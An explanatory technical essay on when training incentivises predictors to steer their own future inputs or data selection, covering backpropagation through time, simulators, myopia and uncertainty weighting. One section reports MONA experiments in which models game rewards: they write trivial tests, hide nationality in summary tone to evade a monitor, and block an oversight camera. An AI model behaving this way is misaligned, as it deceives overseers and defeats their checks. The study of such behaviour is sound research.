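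Suppose a certain opening in the training text is followed equally often by token A and token B. After A, the next token is always the same. After B, it is one of eight equally likely tokens. A model that predicts these probabilities accurately has an expected loss of 1 bit on the choice between A and B. Its expected loss on the following token is 1.5 bits, the average of 0 bits after A and 3 bits after B.

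If the model instead gives A a probability of 90%, its loss on the first choice rises to 1.74 bits. The loss on the following token stays at 1.5 bits because half the passages still contain B, so the total rises from 2.5 bits to 3.24. If the model had written the passages itself and training scored it on predicting them, the same change would cut the total to 0.77 bits.

Teacher forcing can also leave a model worse at planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle in which several paths lead away from a central point, and the model has to list the steps of the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because each later point has a single way onward. In training, the model receives the correct first step even if it predicted the wrong one, so it can get the later steps right by following the only available link. Getting those steps right doesn't help it learn to choose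 the first one. Transformers trained this way failed even on new puzzles of the same kind, although the puzzles can be solved simply by working backwards from the goal.

When people use a model to generate text, its outputs become its inputs. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how errors can then cascade. Bachmann and Nagarajan's simple calculation gives a 200-token answer about an 87% chance of containing an error if each token has a 1% chance of error. A steering output would have effects here too, but generating text does not update the parameters.

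### Oesterheld's toy model

In a comment on janus's post, Caspar Oesterheld reduces the transformer to three components. The data are triplets (x, z₁, z₂), which we can think of as an opening, the next token and the token after that. A shared component f processes x, and two heads, g₁ and g₂, make the predictions:

y = f(x)

prediction of z₁ = g₁(y)

prediction of z₂ = g₂(y, z₁)

The second head receives the true z₁. The loss on z₁ updates f and g₁, and the loss on z₂ updates f and g₂.

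Training does adjust f to help with the later prediction. Suppose x records two coin flips, which are also the values of z₁ and z₂. The first coin lands heads 90% of the time and the second is fair, but f can pass on only one result. If it passes on the first, g₁ makes no errors and g₂ has an average loss of 1 bit. If it passes on the second, g₂ makes no errors and g₁ can only forecast heads with 90% probability, for an average loss of 0.47 bits. Passing on the second result gives the lower total loss, so training favours it even though it makes the earlier prediction worse. The 90% forecast is less informed than it could be, but it is not biased towards an outcome that would make the second flip easier to predict.

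This trade-off depends on limited capacity. In a comment on the post, Krueger asked whether a model with infinite capacity would also sacrifice accuracy on the next token, and Oesterheld replied that he thought it would not. If f had room for both results, it would pass on both, and neither prediction would become less accurate.

Training does not push the head g₁ toward outputs that help g₂. Oesterheld illustrates this with Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Let x be 10, so that z₁ is the tenth number, 55, and z₂ is the eleventh, 89. Suppose g₁ can compute Fibonacci numbers and g₂ is too small to do so. By outputting 55.0000000000034, g₁ could encode the ninth number, 34, in the last digits, and g₂ could add it to 55. But g₂ receives the true value, 55, instead of g₁'s output, so it never gets the extra digits. Those digits make the prediction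 of z₁ slightly worse, so training removes them.

The conclusion can change if g₂ receives g₁'s output during training instead of the true z₁, depending on where the gradient of the loss on z₂ can flow.

| Input to g₂ in training | Path of the gradient from the loss on z₂ | Pressure on the first output to help the second prediction |
|---|---|---|
| True z₁ | To g₂, and to f through y | None |
| Output of g₁, with a stop-gradient | To g₂, and to f through y | None |
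| Output of g₁, without a stop-gradient, but with no update to g₁ from this loss | Also to f through the output of g₁ | Yes, through f |
| Output of g₁, without a stop-gradient, and with updates to g₁ from this loss | Also to g₁ itself | Yes, through both f and g₁ |

Without a stop-gradient, f can lower the loss on z₂ by changing y so that g₁ produces a more useful output. Oesterheld describes this as pressure for f to "trick" g₁ into calculations that help to predict z₂. Developers have to choose whether to stop gradients when they train on generated inputs. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026), a paper on video generation, describes an option that treats the generated inputs as constants but lets gradients flow through stored hidden states.

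Removing the stop-gradient does not change the recorded value of z₂. Without it, the model could gain by hiding useful information in its first output, as with the Fibonacci digits. If token A has an easier continuation than token B, the model still gains nothing by favouring A for that reason, because the passage continues as its author wrote it. That incentive would exist only if the target also depended on the model's output.

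### Three kinds of myopia

People discussing these incentives often ask whether language models are "myopic". janus separates three meanings of the word, each describing something a model might do.

| What a model might do | Example | Does pretraining on fixed text reward it? | janus's term for a model that does not do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think about the future | Anticipate "accountant" in order to predict "an" | Yes, if it improves the current prediction | Cognitively myopic |
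| Trade present accuracy for later accuracy | Pass on the second coin flip instead of the first | Yes, if capacity is limited | Value-myopic, or prediction-myopic |
| Choose outputs for their effects | Favour token A because its continuation is easier | No | Consequence-blind |

The "accountant" example comes from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which tested Qwen-3 models on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose between "a" and "an", a model has to anticipate the noun. The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the internal components that represented "accountant", the probability of "an" fell. Anticipating the noun improves the very next prediction, so the model is looking ahead but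 not pre-caching.

Rhyming looks more like choosing words for their effects. According to *What's the plan?*, a study of rhyming and question answering, earlier work suggests that models may choose a word to prepare for a later rhyme. The evidence for this is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen could change which rhyme the larger Qwen-3 models produced, but the words leading up to it did not fit the new rhyme any better. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could extract information about the coming rhyme from models in three families, but found only one model, Gemma-3-27B, that relied on it.

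If a model prepares its rhymes, it could have learned to do so without any reward for steering. Poets choose words that lead up to a rhyme, so a model that anticipates the rhyme will predict those words better. Pretraining rewards the model for matching the poet's preparation, not for making the later rhyme easier to predict. janus makes the same point about a more worrying case, in which a consequence-blind model that predicts power-seeking people will predict power-seeking actions, and those actions serve the people it simulates.

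Consequence-blindness in this sense describes what training rewards, and janus cautions that a model may still learn goals that training did not reward. It also requires that the training text not depend on the model, which becomes less true as model-written text enters the training data. Bengio and colleagues formalize the idea as consequence-invariant training, which requires that no update or choice of model depend on the effects that deploying the model's answers would have.

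## A predictor trained by backpropagating through its own future inputs

A language model's training text stays the same whatever the model predicts, but some training programs include the process that produces the next observation, such as a physics simulator written in the same software as the predictor. The derivative of a later loss can then pass back through that observation to the output that influenced it. Because the example is no longer a constant, premise 2 of the argument fails, and gradient descent rewards the predictor for steering its future inputs.

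### Backpropagation through time

Backpropagation through time computes the gradient for a program that applies the same parameters at every step, where each step uses the previous step's result. Researchers developed it for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next.

1. Run the program forward for a set number of steps, called the window, and store every intermediate result.
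2. Treat the run as one long computation with a separate copy of the parameters at each step.
3. Work backwards from the last loss. At each step, add the derivative of that step's own loss to the derivative passed back from later steps.
4. Use the sum to find the derivative for that step's copy of the parameters. Then multiply the sum by the rate at which the step's result depends on the previous result, and pass the product back.
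5. Add up the derivatives for all the copies and update the parameters once.

Suppose a state starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by θ, which is currently 3. After two steps the state is 9. If the target is 10, the squared error is 1, and its derivative with respect to the final state is 2 × (9 − 10) = −2. The second step multiplied a state of 3 by θ, so the derivative with respect to θ in that step is −2 × 3 = −6. Backpropagating through the second step multiplies −2 by θ, so the derivative with respect to the state after the first step is −2 × 3 = −6. The first step multiplied a state of 1 by θ, so the derivative with respect to θ in that step is −6 × 1 = −6. The total derivative with respect to θ is −12, and half of it comes from the first step's effect on the error measured after the second step.

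*Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (2017) describes the gradient as a sum over steps, where each term is the effect of a parameter change at one step on all subsequent losses. These effects may include changes to the data, depending on what connects the steps.

### A forecast that affects the next day

In the earlier market example, the agency's forecast changed the variance of the same day's price movement. Suppose instead that the effect arrives a day late. On the first day the agency publishes a, and the price movement is standard noise, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On the second day it publishes b, and the movement is

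y₂ = √(1 − a) × ε

where ε is also standard noise. The accurate forecast is 0 on both days, but a higher first forecast makes the second day calmer. The expected losses are

first day: 1 + a²

second day: (1 − a) + b²

The agency trains its forecasts in a simulator that computes y₂ from this formula, so the software can differentiate it. The chain rule gives the effect of a on the second day's loss:

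d(y₂ − b)²/da = 2(y₂ − b) × (−ε / (2√(1 − a))) = −ε² + bε/√(1 − a)

Because ε² averages 1 and ε averages 0, the second loss adds −1 to the expected gradient on a, whatever the values of a and b. The first loss adds 2a, so the full gradient is 2a − 1. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, the forecast moves to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and eventually settles at 0.5. The gradient on b is 2b, so b stays at 0. The first day's expected loss rises from 1 to 1.25, the second day's falls from 1 to 0.5, and the total falls from 2 to 1.75.

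The −1 is the data part of the gradient. A price record could not supply it, but the simulator can, by holding ε fixed and calculating how y₂ changes with a. The loss function is the same as before and still compares each forecast only with its own day's price.

### Window length, truncation and stop-gradients

Now suppose the agency uses a single parameter θ as its forecast every day, and trains on windows of k days. Each day's movement has a variance of 1 − θ, which depends on the previous day's forecast. The k comparisons between forecast and price each add 2θ to the expected gradient. The first movement in the window depends on a forecast made before the window began, so the software treats it as a constant. The other k − 1 movements each add −1. The expected gradient for the window is

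2kθ − (k − 1)

and it is zero at

θ = (k − 1)/(2k)

| Days in the window | Forecast at which training settles | Average daily loss at that forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.8125 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.7525 |
| Very many | close to 0.5 | close to 0.75 |

A one-day window is ordinary per-example training. A two-day window gives 0.25 instead of the earlier 0.5 because the same number is now used on both days, so the error it introduces counts twice, while the gradient includes its calming effect only once.

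Long windows take a lot of memory and computing time, so developers often use truncated backpropagation through time, which limits how far back the derivatives go. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the method to Williams and Peng (1990). One version cuts a sequence into pieces and backpropagates within each piece. If the agency cuts a ten-day window into five two-day pieces, all ten direct terms remain but only five data terms do, and the forecast settles at 0.25 instead of 0.45.

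Another version backpropagates each loss through only a fixed number of steps. A one-step limit would not change the agency's result, because its forecasts affect only the next day. If the effect took three days to arrive, a full ten-day window would contain seven data terms and the forecast would settle at 0.35. A two-step limit would remove all seven terms and return the forecast to 0. Truncation removes the incentive to steer from the gradient only when the effects take more steps to arrive than the limit allows.

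The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that truncation makes a model focus on short-term influence rather than long-term consequences, and calls this desirable because it favours simpler and more stable models. Truncation also biases the gradient, and *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) points out that there is no general guarantee on the size of the bias. Developers usually choose the window based on the computing resources it requires and its effect on accuracy. Lengthening the window from one day to two could be one of the seemingly harmless changes that Krueger and colleagues warn about.

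Placing a stop-gradient on the forecast where it enters the simulator removes every data term. The forecast then settles at 0 for any window length, although the simulated market still reacts to it. A stop-gradient also works for delayed effects, but the developer has to find every route from an output to a later observation. If the forecast also changed trading volume, and volume changed prices, blocking only the first route would leave some of the incentive in place.

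### Memory, and outputs that return as inputs

Backpropagation through time does not by itself reward steering. If the agency trains a recurrent network on recorded prices, the second day's loss can train the network to carry useful information over from the first day, as in Oesterheld's toy model of a transformer. But y₂ is then a stored number with no derivative with respect to a, so the −1 is missing.

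Weather models are an intermediate case. A typical model predicts the weather a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input to predict the next few hours. Developers often finish training by running the model for several steps and backpropagating through the whole run. The targets are still the recorded weather, so only the model's later inputs depend on its outputs.

*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) compares the gradients from two ways of training such models. Training on single steps from true states gives every step equal weight. Training on the error at the end of a K-step run weights each step by a product of derivatives, which measures how much a small error at that step grows by the end. With the second method, an early output has to be a useful input for later steps as well as an accurate prediction.

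This changes the forecasts. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that versions of its global weather model trained over fewer steps tended to be more accurate at short range and less accurate at long range. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) found that longer training runs steadily reduced the spread among a model's forecasts. Squared error is lowest for the average of the possible outcomes, so a model trained for distant times smooths away whatever it cannot predict that far ahead. Later losses make the early forecasts blurrier, but if a storm came, the model gains nothing by predicting calm weather, even though calm is easier to forecast, because the storm is still the target.

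Training a model on its own outputs changes the inputs it sees and lets later losses contribute to the gradients for earlier steps. List, Chen and colleagues (2024) separated these effects in *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics*. They trained more than 400 networks to correct the errors of approximate simulators, covering a chaotic equation, the flow behind a cylinder, and turbulence. Some networks trained on single steps from true states. Others trained on runs of several steps, either with all derivatives kept or with the derivatives cut between steps. Cutting the derivatives doesn't change the forward run, but it reduces the number of gradient terms in a three-step run from six to three.

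Compared with single-step training, the runs with cut derivatives reduced the error by 33% on average, and the runs with full derivatives reduced it by 92%. Backpropagating across steps therefore helped a great deal on these tasks, which gives developers a strong reason to keep doing it even if they don't want to steer anything.

Chaotic systems limit how long the training runs can be, because they amplify small differences and the derivatives grow too. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026), this growth made training with one loss function unstable on every chaotic system tested, while another loss trained stably. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) reports that one version had stopped improving by the time its training runs covered about 48 hours, while another was still improving after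 fewer steps. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) argues that the best length is rarely one step or the full length of the intended forecast, and depends on how quickly the system amplifies errors.

### Simulators and learned world models

Robotics researchers put the world's response into the computation on purpose. A differentiable simulator is a function F that takes a state s and an action a and returns the next state, along with its derivatives:

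sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

*Improving generalization of robot locomotion policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the backward pass for a loss L:

∂L/∂sₜ = ∂L/∂sₜ₊₁ × ∂F/∂sₜ

∂L/∂aₜ = ∂L/∂sₜ₊₁ × ∂F/∂aₜ

The second equation accounts for an action's effect on the state that follows. This is useful for a walking robot, which is trained to choose actions that bring about the right states. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists Brax, MuJoCo, DiffTaichi and Newton among current simulators for this kind of training. A developer who trained a forecaster inside such a simulator, with its forecasts as the actions, would also be training it to steer the events it forecasts, even if the loss measured only forecast error.

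If nobody has written a simulator, a developer can train a neural network, called a learned world model, to predict how the environment responds, and then backpropagate through that network. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes DreamerV1, a system that learned to choose actions this way, using sequences of states generated by its world model. Because the method needs no derivative of the real environment, it could also apply to a market or a laboratory.

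The incentive then depends on what the world model has learned. If the agency's world model estimated that each unit of forecast lowers the next day's variance by 0.6, the gradient would be 2a − 0.6 and the forecast would settle at 0.3. If the world model had learned no such effect, the forecast would settle at 0, however strongly the real market reacted.

### How the path breaks, and how credit can return

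A gradient cannot pass through a measurement from a real laboratory or through a random choice between separate options, such as the next token of a text. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) states the usual convention that any sampling operation has a gradient of zero.

The agency's simulator avoids this break only because of how its formula is written. It draws the noise ε first, then multiplies it by √(1 − a), and software can differentiate a multiplication. If the program drew y₂ directly from a normal distribution with variance 1 − a, the data would be statistically identical, but the software would return a derivative of zero and the forecast would settle at 0. In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) call the derivative from the first version the pathwise derivative and contrast it with the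 score-function estimator, which works with either version.

To apply the score-function estimator to a whole sequence of steps, the developer multiplies the derivative of the log-probability of each random choice by the sum of all the losses the choice can influence. Schulman and colleagues prove that this gives the correct gradient on average. The method requires only the observed losses, so the environment can be unknown and can even respond in sudden jumps.

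Suppose the agency publishes 0.5 with probability p and 0 otherwise on the first day, and always publishes 0 on the second. The expected total loss over the two days is 1.25 + 0.5 = 1.75 if the first forecast is 0.5, and 1 + 1 = 2 if it is 0. The derivative of the expected total with respect to p is 1.75 − 2 = −0.25, so training raises p until the agency always publishes 0.5 on the first day. If training uses only the first day's loss to update the first forecast, the derivative is 1.25 − 1 = +0.25, and p falls to 0. No derivative passes through the market in either case. Training produces a steering forecast in the first case because it also uses the second day's loss to update the first forecast.

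The score-function estimator usually has higher variance than the pathwise derivative, and the variance tends to grow with the number of sampled quantities. The pathwise derivative has difficulties when small changes have large later effects, as in chaotic systems. DreamerV2, the successor to DreamerV1, could use either kind of gradient. The score-function estimator worked substantially better on Atari games, and backpropagation through the world model worked substantially better on continuous control tasks. DreamerV2's states are discrete samples, and it backpropagated through them with "straight-through" gradients, which replace the missing derivative with an approximation. Discrete outputs therefore don't reliably block credit from later losses.

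### Experiments that remove credit from later steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to language models when training stops crediting early outputs with later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and all later ones. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) credits each step only with its own reward, which can include approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. In the main experiments both methods used the same rewards, so they differed only in how credit passed between steps.

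In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The reward for the code depended on the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed. Easy tests closely correspond to a calm market, because the first output makes the second task easier. After about 500 steps of ordinary training on a sorting problem, the model wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The experiment used ten random seeds for each method.

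In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the data, cash flow gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached roughly that score. The ordinarily trained model exceeded it by conveying nationality through the tone of the summary, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. Changing only the stated nationality sharply lowered the ordinarily trained model's score, but not MONA's.

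The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid on which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when a box goes in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. The researchers varied the horizon, the number of future steps counted in training, much like the agency's window. The agent did not learn to block the camera when the horizon was one step, but increasingly did as the horizon grew. In another test, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed the behaviour. Without this test, short-horizon training might have looked safe only because the agent never discovered the trick.

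In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated rates from the original project's published results for neural-network agents. By the end of ordinary reinforcement learning, agents blocked the camera to score twice in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that the behaviour can return under MONA. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's approval with the result of having a frozen model decide from the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model, and nationality affected decisions again. The agency would have the same problem if its first day's score included the square of the next day's price movement. Training on the first day's score alone would then favour 0.5, because that score would already include the later loss. Cutting credit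 between steps removes the incentive to steer only if each step's score does not depend on that step's consequences.

Farquhar and colleagues do not guarantee that a short-sighted agent will avoid multi-step tricks, even without such a score. The agent can learn the first half of such a trick by accident if that half is also rewarded immediately. It also still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer whose approval it receives.

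Heath tried to replace exact approval with a learned approximation, because a real overseer would be imperfect. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Because they had barely learned the task, their behavior gives little evidence about whether they would learn to cheat with more training.

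## A predictor with a differentiable rule for choosing experiments

Software can also trace a loss back to the choice of data within a single round of training, without backpropagating through a chain of future inputs. This happens when the selection rule is a smooth function of the model's parameters and the software differentiates it together with the prediction error. Each measurement is still a constant in the derivative, but its weight in training varies with the parameters. Premise 2 therefore fails, because the derivative includes the effect of the parameters on which examples the model trains on.

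### How weights enter the gradient

A hard selection rule runs one experiment and ignores the rest. A soft rule assigns each candidate experiment a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. A weight can be the probability of running the experiment, or the factor by which the software multiplies its loss. If wᵢ is the weight of experiment i and ℓᵢ is the loss on its result, training minimises

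L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(θ) ℓᵢ(θ)

and the product rule gives

∇L = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ + Σᵢ ℓᵢ ∇wᵢ

The sum with ∇ℓᵢ is the direct part, a weighted average of per-example gradients. The sum with ∇wᵢ is the data part, which multiplies each experiment's loss by the gradient of its weight. Because the weights add up to 1, descent on the data part moves weight from experiments with high losses to experiments with low ones.

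The agency's price records did not contain the data part of its gradient. But a program that computes its own weights has the formula for them, so automatic differentiation includes the data part unless the programmer puts a stop-gradient on the weights. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) derives the same two terms for a language model trained to be less uncertain about text it samples.

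### Two experiments

Suppose a predictor can run experiment A, whose results have an irreducible squared error of 1.0, or experiment B, whose irreducible squared error is 0.1. Its forecasts for both are already as accurate as possible. It runs A with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is an adjustable score, and otherwise runs B. The expected loss is

L = 1.0p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.9p

The derivative of p with respect to s is p(1 − p), so

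dL/ds = 0.9p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the derivative is 0.225, so descent lowers s and makes the predictable experiment B more likely. With a step size of 1, the probability of A falls from 50% to 44%, then to 39%, and drops below 10% after fifteen steps. The loss approaches 0.1 even though neither forecast has improved.

The data part depends on the current loss, not on how far training could reduce it. Suppose we replace A with an experiment C, on which the predictor's squared error is now 4 but would fall to zero with training. At p = 0.5 the derivative is 0.25 × (4 − 0.1) = 0.975, so descent moves away from C more than four times as fast as it moved away from A. The predictor will learn to predict C only if its error on C falls before the weight on C becomes negligible.

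Moving towards B is not steering as defined earlier, because s is a separate parameter and lowering it makes no forecast less accurate. But if the weights depend on the forecasts, the same gradient produces steering. The solar-cell laboratory made ten extra cells a week of whichever material had the higher forecast. Suppose it instead splits the ten by a logistic function of the difference between the forecasts. With accurate forecasts of 15 for B and 12 for A, B gets 95% of the extra cells. That share rises at a rate of 0.045 per point of B's forecast, and every cell moved from A to B adds 8.99 to the expected loss. The data part for B's forecast is therefore 10 × 0.045 × 8.99, or about 4.1, while the direct part is zero. Descent lowers the forecast for B below 15 and raises the forecast for A above 12. Under the laboratory's original rule, the forecasts would have stayed at 15 and 12.

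### Misreported uncertainty

Selection rules often use the uncertainty that a model reports, since a laboratory learns little from experiments whose results it can already predict. Let uᵢ be the reported uncertainty on question i, and suppose a rule favours uncertain questions by setting

wᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Raising uᵢ increases wᵢ at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and lowers every other weight wⱼ at the rate wᵢwⱼ. Multiplying these changes by the losses and adding them up gives

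dL/duᵢ = wᵢ dℓᵢ/duᵢ + wᵢ(ℓᵢ − L)

where L is the weighted average loss. If the loss is a proper scoring rule, the first term is zero when the report is honest. The second term is negative on any question with a below-average loss, so descent raises the reported uncertainty there. On questions with above-average losses it lowers the report. Training pushes the model to claim uncertainty about easy questions, which gets it more of them.

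Experiments A and B show how far this can go. A common loss for a model that reports a variance v along with its forecast is

ℓ = ½(ln v + e²/v)

where e² is the squared error. On average this is lowest when v equals the expected squared error, so the honest reports are 1.0 for A and 0.1 for B. Let uᵢ be the logarithm of the reported variance, which means the rule picks each experiment in proportion to that variance. With honest reports it picks A 91% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.395. The derivative is +0.095 for A's uncertainty and −0.095 for B's, so descent leaves the honest reports at once. Multiplying out the weights gives

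L = (v_A ln v_A + v_B ln v_B + 1.1) / (2(v_A + v_B))

The formula is symmetric in the two reports, and the loss is lowest when both are 0.55. It is then 0.201, about half the loss from honest reports. The rule now picks B half the time instead of 9% of the time, and the reports no longer show which experiment is noisier. With a stop-gradient on the weights, honest reports would be stable.

If the rule instead favoured questions the model answers confidently, the second term would change sign. Training would then exaggerate the model's confidence on easy questions and its uncertainty on hard ones.

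Weighting examples by reported uncertainty can make a model neglect hard data even when the reported uncertainty matches its actual errors. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a simple sine wave with the loss above. That loss divides each squared error by the reported variance, so it gives little weight to regions that the network fits badly. As the network improves in the regions it already fits, its reported variance there falls and their weight rises. After ten million updates it still had not fitted the whole wave, while a network trained on plain squared error did so in about 100,000. In a dataset of sliding objects, the neglected examples were the most important because they recorded physical interactions.

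Seitzer and colleagues correct the imbalance by multiplying the loss by the reported variance v raised to a chosen power, with a stop-gradient on this factor. The stop-gradient is essential because, if the power is 1 and the software differentiates the factor too, the expected loss becomes ½(v ln v + e²). This loss is lowest when v is about 0.37, whatever the size of the errors.

Some methods for fine-tuning language models also compute weights from the model's own outputs. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes multiplying the loss on each token of a demonstration by the probability the model gave that token, with a stop-gradient on the weight. If the correct token has a probability of 10%, its loss is 2.30 and its weighted loss is 0.23. Lowering the probability to 5% would raise the loss to 3.00 but cut the weighted loss to 0.15. Without the stop-gradient, training would therefore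 lower the probability of any correct token whenever it is below 37%. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods and writes their weights as fixed during the backward pass. It notes that the resulting formula supplies a gradient and need not equal the objective that training minimises.

A loss weight that depends on the outcome can distort a model's forecasts even with a stop-gradient on the weight. Suppose one token follows a given text 60% of the time and another 40%. Weighting each token's loss by its probability cancels the usual extra push on unlikely tokens, so every occurrence pushes equally hard and the forecast for the more common token moves towards 100%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to outcomes the model predicted confidently, also distorts forecasts. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020)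 proves that the forecasts that minimise it can be overconfident or underconfident. For an event with a true probability of 90%, a simple version of the loss is lowest at a forecast of about 77%.

A system can also be designed to favour easy examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, train an image classifier that may decline to answer. One output predicts the label, another determines whether to accept the image, and the loss covers mainly the accepted images. Both outputs share most of the network, so the gradient reaches the predictor as well as the selector. On a standard set of small photographs, the error rate was 6.79% when the network answered every time and 0.32% when it answered 70% of the time. Geifman and El-Yaniv penalise the network for answering less often than a set target, so that it doesn't accept only the easiest images. They also add a third output that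 is trained to predict the label of every training image, because without it the network focuses on a subset before it has learned useful features.

### Hard choices and ways around them

Many laboratories run the experiment with the highest score (argmax) or the k experiments with the highest scores (top-k). A small change in the scores usually leaves the ranking unchanged. In the two-experiment example, a rule that runs A when s is positive and B otherwise has a loss of 1.0 for A and 0.1 for B. The derivative of this loss with respect to s is zero everywhere except at the jump at s = 0, where it does not exist. Ordinary backpropagation therefore provides no gradient toward choosing B.

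Several methods produce a usable gradient from a choice between separate options. The table applies them to the two experiments at p = 0.5, where the derivative of the expected loss is 0.225.

| Method | Gradient for the score | Does it need the loss on the experiment not chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax with ordinary backpropagation | 0 | No |
| Softmax weights | 0.225 | Yes |
| Gumbel-softmax at temperature 1 | 0.15 on average | Yes |
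| Straight-through | 0.9 | Yes |
| Score-function | 0.5 after A, −0.05 after B, 0.225 on average | No |

Softmax relaxation replaces the choice with smooth weights, like those used above. A temperature setting controls how sharply the weights favour the highest score. The software has to calculate the loss on every candidate, which is possible with stored data or a simulator.

Gumbel-softmax keeps the randomness of a sampled choice. *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) describes how to draw an exact sample by adding Gumbel noise to each option's log-probability and choosing the option with the highest total. Gumbel-softmax replaces that choice with a softmax, so each sample is a blend of the options. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) shows that the blend becomes a single choice as the temperature approaches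 zero. In the example, the average gradient then rises from 0.15 to the correct 0.225.

A straight-through estimator makes a hard choice on the forward pass and, on the backward pass, treats the threshold as if its output equalled its input. The loss changes by 0.9 between B and A, so the estimate is 0.9, which is four times too large but has the right sign. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) notes that the sign is right for a single layer of such choices but is not guaranteed to be right with more layers. The error can matter in practice. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), networks with a simple straight-through estimator in the hidden layer stayed below about 93% accuracy, while networks with a different estimator there reached more than 98%.

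For the score-function estimator, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Multiplying these by the losses, 1.0 for A and 0.1 for B, gives estimates of 0.5 and −0.05. The estimator uses only the loss on the experiment that took place, so it can restore the incentive in a real laboratory. A developer who keeps a hard rule and adds this estimator, perhaps only to make the rule trainable, also adds the preference for predictable experiments.

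### Rules trained to choose informative data

A preference for easy data is usually unwelcome in science, and researchers have designed objectives that reward useful data instead. In Bayesian experimental design, the experimenter starts with probabilities for some unknown quantity m and picks the experiment expected to reveal most about it:

expected information gain = E[ln p(m | results) − ln p(m)]

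Suppose the experimenter is uncertain about the true average of A's results, with a belief variance of 3, but nearly certain about B's, with a belief variance of 0.01. If the beliefs and the noise follow normal distributions, the information gain from one measurement is ½ ln(1 + belief variance / noise variance). This is 0.69 for A and 0.05 for B, so the experimenter picks A although its results are far noisier. If the experimenter already knew A's average, measuring A would provide no information about it, despite the noise.

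*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova et al., 2021) trains a neural network that maps the results so far to the next measurement to take.

1. Draw the unknown quantities at random from the starting beliefs.
2. Let the network choose a series of measurements, and simulate each result.
3. Compare how probable the whole record is under the true quantities with its average probability under the true quantities and a set of randomly drawn alternatives.
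4. Update the network to make the true quantities stand out more.

When the results vary smoothly with the design, the derivative passes through the simulated measurements to the network's earlier choices. Otherwise, Foster and colleagues use a score-function estimator. Either way, the gradient trains only the network that chooses the designs. Fixed formulas supply the probabilities, so there is no learned predictor whose predictions could change.

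In one test, the network had to locate two hidden signal sources with 30 measurements. It searched in a spiral until it found a strong signal, then measured repeatedly near the source. The estimated information gain was at least 10.9, compared with about 8.8 for the best fixed plan and 8.3 for random positions. In a smaller problem with two measurements, the network chose the first position to prepare for the second measurement, rather than the position where a single measurement would reveal the most. Looking ahead is useful here because the objective rewards information about the sources.

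Wang, Pham and colleagues apply a similar idea to stored data in *Optimizing Data Usage via Differentiable Rewards* (2019). A separate scorer network weights the training examples that the main model learns from. The scorer's reward for an example is the product of two gradients, the main model's gradient on that example and its gradient on a fixed development set that resembles the intended use. For a model with a single parameter, gradients of −16 and −3 give a reward of 48. The reward is positive because training on the example would also lower the development loss. An example that the model already predicts perfectly has a gradient of zero, so its reward is zero, however low its loss is.

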